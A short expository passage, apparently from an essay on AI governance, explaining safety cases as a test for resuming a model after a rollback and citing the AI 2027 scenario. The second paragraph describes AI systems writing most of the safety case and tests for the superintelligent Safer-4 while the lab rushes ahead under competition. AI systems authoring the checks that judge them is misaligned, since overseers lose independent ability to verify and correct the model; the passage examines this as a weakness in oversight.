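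A safety case would give a lab a clearer test for resuming. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. After a rollback, the lab would have to explain what caused the fault, why the new training avoids it, and why its tests would have caught the fault if it had returned. A lab that had only repeated its old training would struggle to explain why the new training avoids the fault. Because a safety case applies to one context, the lab would need a new one before it moved the rebuilt model from limited tests to running its research.

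The value of a safety case depends on who writes and judges it. In *AI 2027*, people read safety cases at every step, but AI systems write most of the safety case for the superintelligent Safer-4 and most of its tests. Some staff beg for more time to check it. OpenBrain continues anyway because DeepCent is close behind.
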